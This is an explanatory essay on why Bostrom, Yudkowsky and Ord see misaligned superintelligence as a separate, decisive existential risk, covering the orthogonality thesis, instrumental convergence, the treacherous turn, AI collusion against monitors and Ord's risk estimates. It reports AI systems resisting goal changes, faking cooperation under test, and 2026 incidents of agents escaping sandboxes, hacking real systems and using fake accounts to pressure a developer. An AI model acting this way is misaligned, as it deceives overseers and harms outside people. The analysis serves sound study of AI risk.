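# Why Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ord treat misaligned AI as a separate and decisive existential risk

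## What does it mean to call a risk existential, separate and decisive?

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are familiar candidates. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky add the less familiar risk of an artificial intelligence that pursues the wrong goals and that people can no longer stop. All three hold that such an AI could destroy humanity's future by itself, even in an otherwise peaceful and well-ordered world.

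Other researchers think AI endangers civilisation mainly by worsening other threats, such as war, economic instability and the loss of public trust. They think a catastrophe would come from many crises reinforcing one another and would not require a machine to take over.

### The three authors and where the idea came from

Bostrom was the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes himself as an Oxford ethicist who came to the subject reluctantly, after years of work on global health and poverty. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His bluntest statement of the case is "AGI Ruin", an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly a person's range of abilities.

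People worried about machines long before Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ord did. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, and to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 against giving machines purposes at odds with human intentions. She credits the discussion since 2000 to Yudkowsky's informal writings, and its systematic form to Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave "badly programmed superintelligence" one short paragraph, in which a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. For further analysis, he referred readers to "Friendly AI 0.9", a text Yudkowsky had put online in 2001.

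In 2002, Bostrom ranked the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability. He put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. Twelve years later he wrote a whole book about the danger. Ord, who worked at the same institute, credits Bostrom with the term "existential risk" in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, and by 2020 Ord had moved AI to the top of the list. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay presupposes two theses that Bostrom had set out in 2012 under their now standard names. Because the three men learned from one another, their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions would.

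### Existential catastrophe and existential risk

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic ...". Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

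An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but writers sometimes confuse the two. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a model in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They presumably meant a catastrophe, since any global pandemic carries at least a tiny risk of extinction.

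Both definitions rest on the word "potential", so a collapse of civilisation can count alongside extinction. Bostrom borrows the reasoning from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants could live on for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Bostrom roughly estimates that if at least a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, extinction would prevent 10^18 years of human life, or at least 10^16 lives of normal length.

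Suppose that a few thousand people survive Parfit's second war, live by foraging, and never rebuild civilization. Humanity is not extinct, but it has lost nearly everything it could have become, and by the reasoning above, that is the main loss in extinction. An unrecoverable collapse therefore belongs in the same class as extinction.

A disaster must be unrecoverable to count as existential. One that kills billions but gives way to rebuilding after a thousand years falls outside the definition, and Ord expressly excludes "new dark ages" for that reason. EA Forum's *existential catastrophe* requires a collapse to be both global and irreversible. Bostrom thinks one might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually even after a global thermonuclear war, so anyone who predicts permanent collapse needs to explain why they would fail. His 2002 paper suggests one reason, which is that industrial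 society has been using up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, and a second attempt might have to do without them. Even so, he judged permanent stagnation of this kind much less probable than sudden extinction.

Ord adds a third kind of catastrophe, the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. An AI that took control and kept everyone alive, fed and powerless for ever would therefore have caused an existential catastrophe without killing anybody. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes between irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, and uses the phrase "AI extinction risk" only for extinction.

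Ord deliberately leaves the boundaries of the concept vague. He requires only that most of humanity's potential be lost, and he allows for a remote chance of recovery without saying how remote. A world tyranny with a one in ten chance of falling, for example, has damaged the future without quite destroying it. One way to deal with such cases is to ask how much expected value an event removes, where expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests, though she doesn't claim to prove it, that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. If she is right, permanence is a matter of degree, and calling an event final means that the chance of recovery is very low.

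### Misaligned AI and superintelligence

If the owner of a household robot tells it to make sure there are no dirty dishes in the sink, the robot might throw them in the bin. This meets the stated goal, but the owner wanted clean dishes. An AI is misaligned (Ord writes "unaligned") when its goals differ from what its makers or humanity want. It can be misaligned without being malicious or malfunctioning. In this example, the owner loses some dishes and can word the next instruction better.

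Yudkowsky (2022) sets a very low bar for success in *AGI Ruin*: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He does not demand a machine that shares human values exactly, or proof that it is safe. An AI that flattered its users and lied to them would pass if it left some people alive. Most researchers use the word "alignment" more broadly and would call that AI misaligned. This difference matters when someone cites a misbehaving chatbot as evidence for or against the existential claim, which concerns only wrong goals that would leave humanity no future if fully pursued.

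A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. This definition excludes the narrower superhuman programs that have existed for years. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing system, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But it could not write a letter. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion at once.

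The classic argument requires an AI to be both superintelligent and misaligned. A misaligned robot of ordinary ability would do only limited damage, and a superintelligence with the right goals might be the most useful thing anyone ever built. Some writers don't require full superintelligence. Kasirzadeh notes that Joseph Carlsmith, for example, allows that an AI with extreme powers in a narrower range could be enough.

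### Two claims inside "separable"

People who treat AI as a separate risk may be making a causal claim, that a misaligned AI could cause the catastrophe without a war, famine or social collapse. Or they may be making a claim about estimation, that a forecaster can give the risk from AI its own probability. The two claims are easy to confuse because a table with "AI" on one line and "nuclear war" on the next looks like a list of independent causes.

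An invented case pulls them apart. Suppose that an AI could seize control only during a war between great powers, when generals had handed it their weapons and nobody had time to check what it was doing. Let the chance of such a war this century be 20 per cent, and let the AI succeed in one such war out of ten. The chance of an AI catastrophe is then

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent. The forecaster has a perfectly good figure for AI and can print it on a line of its own. Yet the causal claim is false in this world, since without the war the AI never gets its opening. Diplomats who halved the chance of war would also halve the figure for AI, without touching a line of code.

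A separate estimate for AI, such as Ord's 1 in 10, therefore cannot show by itself that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without help from other crises. That requires an argument about what a misaligned AI could do in a world without them. Conversely, a misaligned AI might be able to cause a catastrophe in peacetime, while the chance of anyone building it carelessly depended on how hard governments were racing each other. The causal claim would then hold, but a forecaster could hardly estimate the risk without first taking a view on politics.

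Bostrom's early method of estimating humanity's chances, which he called the direct way, runs into the same difficulty. The forecaster lists the specific ways of failing, gives each a probability, and subtracts the total from one. The subtraction works only if each possible history is counted once, so the war in the example above must go under "war" or "AI", but not both. Bostrom knew that the entries depend on each other; one of the questions he wanted answered was whether superintelligence would arrive before advanced nanotechnology. Forecasters can also split the total by outcome instead of cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* puts a gradual, permanent loss of human control on a different probability branch from a civilisation-scale catastrophe, although AI is involved in both.

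### Two uses of "decisive"

Ord uses "decisive" to describe an event that settles the future and leaves nothing more to try. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that adds up to a bad outcome, and he calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history".

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "decisive" to describe a lead in power. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The holder could be a government as well as an AI.

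A risk can be decisive in Ord's sense without involving the decisive advantage Bostrom describes, and the reverse is also true. A nuclear war that wiped out humanity would be decisive in Ord's sense even if nobody had gained an advantage over anyone. A government or an AI with Bostrom's advantage might use it gently or give it up, and no catastrophe would follow. The case against misaligned AI involves both senses, because an AI with an overwhelming lead would only have to succeed once, and nobody could then reverse the result. Yudkowsky makes this point about engineering with the phrase "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not learn from one that killed everyone.

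A decisive event does not have to be sudden, because finality and speed are different properties. Kasirzadeh builds suddenness into the definition when she describes the conventional view as a hypothesis about "abrupt large-scale events". She has grounds for that, since the best-known scenarios are abrupt. Yudkowsky, for example, pictures everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. But the older writings already separate finality from speed. In 2002, Bostrom used the name "whimpers" for a category in which advanced civilisations lose "gradually but irrevocably" whatever made them worth having. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on risks from step-by-step AI development, cites that category as a forerunner.

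Ord's treatment of climate change shows most clearly what he means by an existential catastrophe. As Convergence Analysis quotes him, he worries that people alive now might lock in a disaster that arrives much later, and he would date the catastrophe to when it is locked in. His estimates for slow-moving dangers likewise concern the "point of no return". He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which may do permanent damage even though nobody suffers that day.

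That is in some tension with his remark about a single event, since a long series of AI-caused harms looks like the sort of "combination" he excludes. Yet if the series ends in something irreversible, there must have been a last moment when people could still have prevented it. They may well not notice that moment. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Convergence Analysis also quotes, expects that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats the single event and the long trajectory as compatible ways of examining risk, which seems the more sensible reading.

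*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" in a different sense, for rapid breakdowns in which many AI systems interact and bring down power grids or financial markets. Such a breakdown has a clear trigger, but it need not involve any AI with harmful goals. For Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ord, a misaligned AI is decisive because people lose the power to correct it, which could happen well before any visible disaster.

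## How could one misaligned AI settle humanity's future by itself?

Suppose a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake and builds a superintelligence whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) describes how it could turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. It would do this without malice, and no war or famine would have to come first.

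Most people who find this absurd can give a reason, such as that the AI would never get that powerful, that it would be clever enough to see that paperclips don't matter, that it would have no reason to hurt anyone, or that the programmers would notice the problem in testing and switch it off. Bostrom answers each of these doubts, and the answers together make up his argument. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which maps the argument's logical structure, Betz (2017) gives the conclusion as a "plausible default outcome". This means that disaster is roughly what to expect if nobody takes special precautions, not that it is certain.

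### From fast growth to an overwhelming lead

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the growth of an AI's ability with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 6*, her notes for an online reading group on the book, that human researchers supply most of the effort at first. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI supplies most of it, and each improvement makes the AI better at producing the next one.

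Such a feedback loop need not be fast. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI supplies all the effort itself and doubles its ability in the first six months. If recalcitrance stays constant, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, take five years. If recalcitrance falls so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months, which never add up to more than a year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the AI improves by the same amount each month and there is no explosion.

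Bostrom's argument therefore depends on recalcitrance staying low. He suggests that an AI might quickly read most of the internet, that its owners could buy it far more hardware, or that it might lack only one insight. In 2003 he thought the step from human level to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". By 2014 he expected it to take anything from minutes to a few years, though he did not rule out decades.

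The speed of an AI's growth affects how far the leading developer can get ahead of its rivals. A developer with a six-month lead would finish before anyone else had started if the climb to superintelligence took a week, but if it took twenty years, competitors would reach each stage soon afterwards. This is why Bostrom thinks fast growth could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the position to that of the United States when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not: it could have used them to win outright, or waited and lost the advantage. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence might develop weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power", in which case nobody could stop it from pursuing a goal such as making paperclips.

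### Why intelligence would not correct the goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An AI that could outwit humanity might therefore still pursue a goal that people find pointless, such as making paperclips. It would know that its makers never wanted the Earth turned into paperclips, but that knowledge would not give it a reason to care.

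Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that any fully rational being would act on them. Bostrom's thesis can hold even if they are right, because an AI might plan extremely well, and be just as dangerous, without whatever faculty lets a mind grasp such truths.

Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare as well as one devoted to paperclips. Bostrom is pessimistic because he also claims that a goal such as calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

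Bostrom argues that even an AI with a pointless goal could be dangerous because of instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. All of these would help the paperclip AI make more paperclips. For instance, if its programmers changed its goal to making staples, the world would end up with fewer paperclips, so by its present goal it should prevent the change. Bostrom applies this reasoning to people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

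Modest goals don't obviously solve the problem. An AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, and then to check its checks, as long as it had no better use for them. Grace suggests some preferences that might avoid this, such as aversion to risk or a short time horizon.

The paperclip AI takes control because control is useful for making paperclips, not because it lusts for power. This answers the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint, quoted in Grace's *Superintelligence 12*, that such scenarios "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker also writes that being smart is not the same as wanting something, which is very close to the orthogonality thesis.

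Bostrom himself points to a more serious limitation, which is that an agent surrounded by others of similar power may lose more than it gains by grabbing resources. He also admits that nobody fully understands how superintelligences would behave if they were unsure whether they had rivals. So the case for unlimited expansion is strongest for an AI that already has an overwhelming lead, and a reader who rejects the fast takeoff has some reason to doubt this step too.

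### Why testing might not catch it

Bostrom argues that a misaligned AI could pass the tests programmers would presumably run before trusting it with anything important. He calls this scenario the treacherous turn, and describes it in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. The AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so more convincingly as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation".

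The paperclip AI's goal stays the same throughout. While its owners can still switch it off, the best way for it to get more paperclips is to run the factory well and do as they ask, so its early test results would look just like those of a safe AI. Once they can no longer switch it off, it can get more paperclips by ignoring them.

Bostrom also describes a version in which the AI doesn't deceive anyone at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, so it gives helpful answers and earns the sponsor money, because it knows no better method. Later it learns that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Before then, the AI has no hidden plan for even the most thorough inspection to find.

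If a dangerous AI would pass every test, no amount of good behaviour can prove that an AI is safe, and one could even suspect that a treacherous AI already exists. But Bostrom's argument only requires good behaviour to be weak evidence of safety whenever an AI would gain by faking it, not a sign of danger. Evaluators could still learn something by observing an AI that believed nobody was watching, or by reading its goals from its internal workings if they had a reliable way to do so.

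### What Yudkowsky adds

Most of Yudkowsky's 2022 essay is about why engineers would fail to prevent the outcome.

Yudkowsky starts from the point that an AI has a reason to keep people alive as long as it needs their work. If it killed everyone who ran the power stations, it would soon lose its own electricity. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could end this dependence given any ordinary way of affecting the world, such as an internet connection. In his example, an AI gets advanced nanotechnology with the help of people who don't know whom they are working for, and can then make whatever it needs. He presents this as a minimum because he assumes a superintelligence would think of something better. Doubts about nanotechnology therefore aren't enough to refute him, but he still needs to show that some such route would be quick enough to escape notice.

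The "first critical try" is the moment when somebody first runs a system able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger lies in this moment. He considers alignment solvable in principle, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky expects the first try to fail because "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far". His main evidence is human evolution. For as long as humans have existed, natural selection has rewarded only passing on genes. It produced people who could reach the Moon, but they don't have passing on genes as their goal, and they invented contraception. Similarly, he argues, training an AI to score well on some measure does not give it the goal of scoring well on that measure, let alone the goal its trainers had in mind.

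He explains the asymmetry by the different ways beliefs and goals are corrected. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, which training can penalise, so many different systems should converge on accurate beliefs. The world doesn't correct goals in this way, and two AIs with different goals may behave identically throughout training and differ only in situations that training never covered. The human raters who score an AI's answers add to the problem because they make predictable errors, and an AI can earn a high score by exploiting those errors as well as by doing what the raters want.

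Evolution is a single case, as Yudkowsky concedes, and training an AI differs from it in many ways. Ord pointed out one difference in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. The game-playing programs of the 2010s had no information about human values, whereas language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord concluded that the challenge is no longer to give AIs enough information about ethics but to make them care. That is real progress, but making AIs care is the part of the problem that the orthogonality thesis concerns.

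Yudkowsky doubts that people could protect themselves by setting several AIs to watch one another, because he expects even twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. They might be able to read one another's code and so make agreements they could trust, while humans could neither join those agreements nor verify them. For example, people might ask an AI with the secret goal of making paperclips to check the designs of one with the secret goal of making staples. The first AI could approve a dangerous design in return for half the universe.

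A cruder kind of cooperation has already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Agents working on similar tasks have an obvious reason to cooperate, so the incident only modestly supports Yudkowsky's claim about superintelligences with conflicting goals. It does count against any safety plan that relies on AIs obeying instructions to stay apart.

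### The deadline

Yudkowsky thinks competition rules out waiting until alignment is solved, even for a careful developer. Computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he supposes that two years after one developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. An agreement among the leading developers would only delay this unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

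In his view, the leader would therefore have to use its own AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He called this a "pivotal act", which MIRI's later edition of the essay changes to "pivotal use". His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips that AI runs on. He does not recommend this and offers it only to indicate how much power the task would take. Any AI powerful enough for the task would also be dangerous, so building it would itself be a critical try.

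The deadline depends on politics more than any other part of the argument does. If governments managed to halt AI development together, there would be no deadline. Yudkowsky claims only that once somebody runs a misaligned superintelligence, no further crisis is needed to settle humanity's future.

The claim that misaligned AI is a separate risk rests on speed and independence. An AI that overtakes everyone within weeks doesn't need a war to weaken its opponents, and one that can supply itself doesn't need society to hand over its infrastructure. The catastrophe is decisive because nobody gets a second attempt, and because the AI can hide the mistake until it is too late to correct. A slow, well-hidden failure could be decisive without being a separate risk if the AI had to wait for a human crisis before it could act.

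### Would it happen that fast?

Grace found the case for a fast takeoff weak when she read it in 2014. To show how far a project might be from crossover, she imagined that Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, the time saved lets Google make its next improvements only 0.05 per cent faster. She also looked at renewable energy, where public funding had swung sharply since the 1970s, and saw surprisingly little effect on the pace of technical progress. If effort and progress are that loosely connected, the extra effort an AI puts into improving itself might achieve less than Bostrom expects.

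*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a journal review of Bostrom's book, reports two more doubts. The economist Robin Hanson thinks of intelligence as a collection of useful skills, with no single place to improve it, so he can't see how one project could outpace the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might hit a "wall" of growing complexity that also limits human minds. Ord notes that Bengio has since become one of the prominent scientists warning about existential risk from AI.

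In his 2024 talk, Ord gave a more specific reason for doubt. Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability, because he saw nothing special about that range. Ord replied that the range is special for language models, because they learn from text that humans wrote. Training on that text pulls them up towards human level, where they might level off. New methods might take them further, but perhaps more slowly. He added that language models were "not (inherently) agents", so the classic scenario did not directly apply to them.

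Both points have weakened since. Developers now routinely build agents out of language models, as Ord thought they would be able to, and the models far surpass the best humans in parts of mathematics. That progress was a major reason for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind, announced in the November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

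The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate later that month, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high chance for a sceptic of fast timelines to give, since 2029 was only about two years away. Patel and Erdil disagree mostly about when AI will reach expert level, but Bostrom's argument depends more on what happens afterwards. Someone could accept Erdil's date and still expect AI to improve rapidly after that.

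If the climb turns out to be slow, the argument is somewhat weaker. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* revisits an earlier post arguing that one group could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI changed the world only 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution did. The review identifies an important flaw in one of the post's key arguments and advises against including the post in an annual collection. However, speed can be a problem even if nobody takes over within days. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that human institutions would have no time for slow trial and error even if the change took much longer than that.

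### What the break-ins of 2026 reveal about goals and concealment

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into the real computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

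Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already identified the underlying faults as motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

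In the second fault, the models did harm without malice because it served an assigned task, which is a small, real instance of what worries Bostrom. But the task was hacking, the usual safeguards were off, and the testers had said that none of it was real. Nothing in the four cases suggests that a model had acquired a lasting goal of its own or was trying to gain power.

The lack of concealment is mildly reassuring about these models, since an AI biding its time would hardly draw attention to itself by clumsily getting into strangers' computers. This openness is much weaker evidence about future systems, because Bostrom expects an AI to hide its intentions only if it understands its situation well enough to benefit from hiding them.

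In a separate and more troubling case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. So it tried to deceive someone who could block its task, which falls far short of deceiving its overseers about its goals.

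Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved them, or they may have detected that they were being tested. If they detected the test, their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. This is the problem that the treacherous turn describes, and it can arise even if no model is plotting anything.

### The case since 2025

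Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They focus mostly on how developers make modern AIs, which they compare to growing something rather than designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win. A novice playing a top chess program can't predict its moves either, but can predict that it will win. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

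Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it relies on a sharp break between AIs too weak to threaten anyone and AIs too strong to stop, but barely argues for the fast takeoff that would produce that break. If abilities rise gradually, researchers can test their methods on each generation of AI and carry them over to the next. Yudkowsky could reply that even gradual progress includes a first system capable of winning, and that all the earlier tests were on systems that weren't. That is true, but the earlier tests are more useful when the gap between that system and the one before it is smaller. Gradual progress would therefore make the critical try considerably more likely to succeed, though it wouldn't remove the need for one.

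Bostrom's recent work focuses more on how much of the danger to accept than on whether it exists. In 2003 he already thought the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help remove other existential risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he considers the interests of people alive today, who will otherwise die of ageing and disease, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it in full. The calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, whose loss was his main reason in 2013 for treating extinction as much worse than other disasters.

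## How does Ord reach 1 in 10, and where does great-power war fit?

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates how likely each danger is to destroy humanity's potential in the next hundred years. He puts the chance for unaligned AI at 1 in 10, more than half of the total risk he estimates from all causes.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
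| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other dangers of human origin, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 |
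| Exploding stars | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001 |
| **All causes** | **1 in 6** | **16.7** |

Ord's estimates for the separate risks add up to about 19 per cent, slightly more than his total of 1 in 6. Adding them overstates the total because it double-counts the chance of two such disasters in the same century. If the causes were independent, the total would be 17.8 per cent, and rounding easily explains the remaining difference.

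Ord ranks nuclear war surprisingly low among existential risks. In 2024 he said he knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with existing arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation.

### How he builds the AI figure

Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, got Ord to break the AI figure into two parts. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he gave an 80 per cent chance that humanity will come through the transition still in charge of its future, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that it won't:

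0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

Ord said the 50 per cent matched his own reading of the field as well as surveys of AI experts and the public. The expert surveys are weaker evidence than this suggests. In the one Ord cites in the book, researchers gave on average a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Some participants were asked instead about all occupations, and their date for a 50 per cent chance was 2138, after the end of Ord's century.

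The 20 per cent relies more on judgement. Ord observes that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the Earth's future because of their intelligence and their ability to learn and work together. Something more intelligent could take control from them in the way Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. Ord adds that the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful.

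Sceptics often reply that anyone predicting something so extraordinary should have to prove it. Ord thinks this rule may be useful in scientific debate but is a poor guide to what to believe. He sees no reason to begin nearly certain that humans will keep control, so he would start with a probability between 5 and 95 per cent and adjust his estimate in light of the evidence. He accepts that reasonable people will reach different estimates because there is so little evidence.

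Koehler's better objection was that nobody wants this outcome, so people would surely refuse to switch on a machine with an obvious one in five chance of ruining everything. Ord answered that the danger will probably never be obvious. Some developers will think the risk is 50 per cent and others 2 per cent, and those with the lowest estimates will go ahead, under economic or military pressure. He pointed out that the prospect of mutual destruction did not stop governments from building nuclear weapons, and that some strategists counted it as an advantage.

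Ord's 1 in 10 therefore already includes a forecast about politics and an allowance for future efforts to reduce the danger. If humanity kept mostly ignoring existential risks, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He halves that because he expects near misses and clearer warning signs to make people act, especially on AI and engineered pandemics.

### How rough the figure is

Ord says his estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that means about 3 to 30 per cent. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even this range surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject. For the largest risks, the true figure could also be many times lower than the estimate, but it has little room to be higher because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

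In the interview, Ord sounded less attached to the number than the table might suggest. He said his 10 per cent was "not all that different, really, from 2%", because with so little evidence it would not take much to shift someone from one to the other. He also thought people should do much the same things at either level. His figure is an average over a wide range of possible answers, so he expects it to move a lot as evidence comes in.

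Ord's 1 in 10 is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk", since an AI that had gone badly wrong might still keep people alive, though permanently powerless, because it found them interesting.

### Risks and risk factors

Ord's table has no line for great-power war, which is war between the world's most powerful countries or blocs. He treats it as a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, usually by worsening the threats that could cause one directly. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry based on Ord's book, uses the term "security factor" for something that makes such a catastrophe less likely, as better education might.

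A threat can be both a risk and a risk factor. Ord puts the direct risk from climate change at 0.1 per cent, but guesses that it adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point as a risk factor, largely by straining governments and international relations.

To measure a risk factor, Ord imagines pressing a button that removes it and asks how much of the total risk would disappear. If people could be sure that the great powers would not fight each other in the next hundred years, he thinks about a tenth of the risk would go:

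1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points.

This is about 17 times the figure for nuclear war, and far more than all the natural risks combined. Only the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories of human-made danger are larger.

Even if peace between the great powers removed all nuclear risk, that would account for only 0.1 of the 1.7 points. The natural and environmental risks are too small to make up much of the difference, so nearly all of it must come from AI, engineered pandemics and the catch-all categories. Ord doesn't say how he would divide it among them, but the reasons he gives, more international cooperation and less building of weapons, plausibly apply to all of them.

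### Why the contributions overlap

The contributions of different risk factors need not add up to the total risk. For example, the hypothetical AI from the beginning of this report could seize control only during a war and posed a 2 per cent risk. Abolishing war would remove that whole risk, and so would never building the AI. Each factor therefore contributes 2 percentage points, but together they also contribute only 2, because that is the total risk.

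A more realistic case, again with invented numbers, has an AI that is dangerous in peacetime but more dangerous in war. Suppose that the chance of a great-power war this century is 1 in 3. If there is a war, governments cut corners on safety and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 13 per cent. If there isn't, it is 8.5 per cent. The overall risk from AI is then

(1/3 × 13) + (2/3 × 8.5) = 4.33 + 5.67 = 10 per cent.

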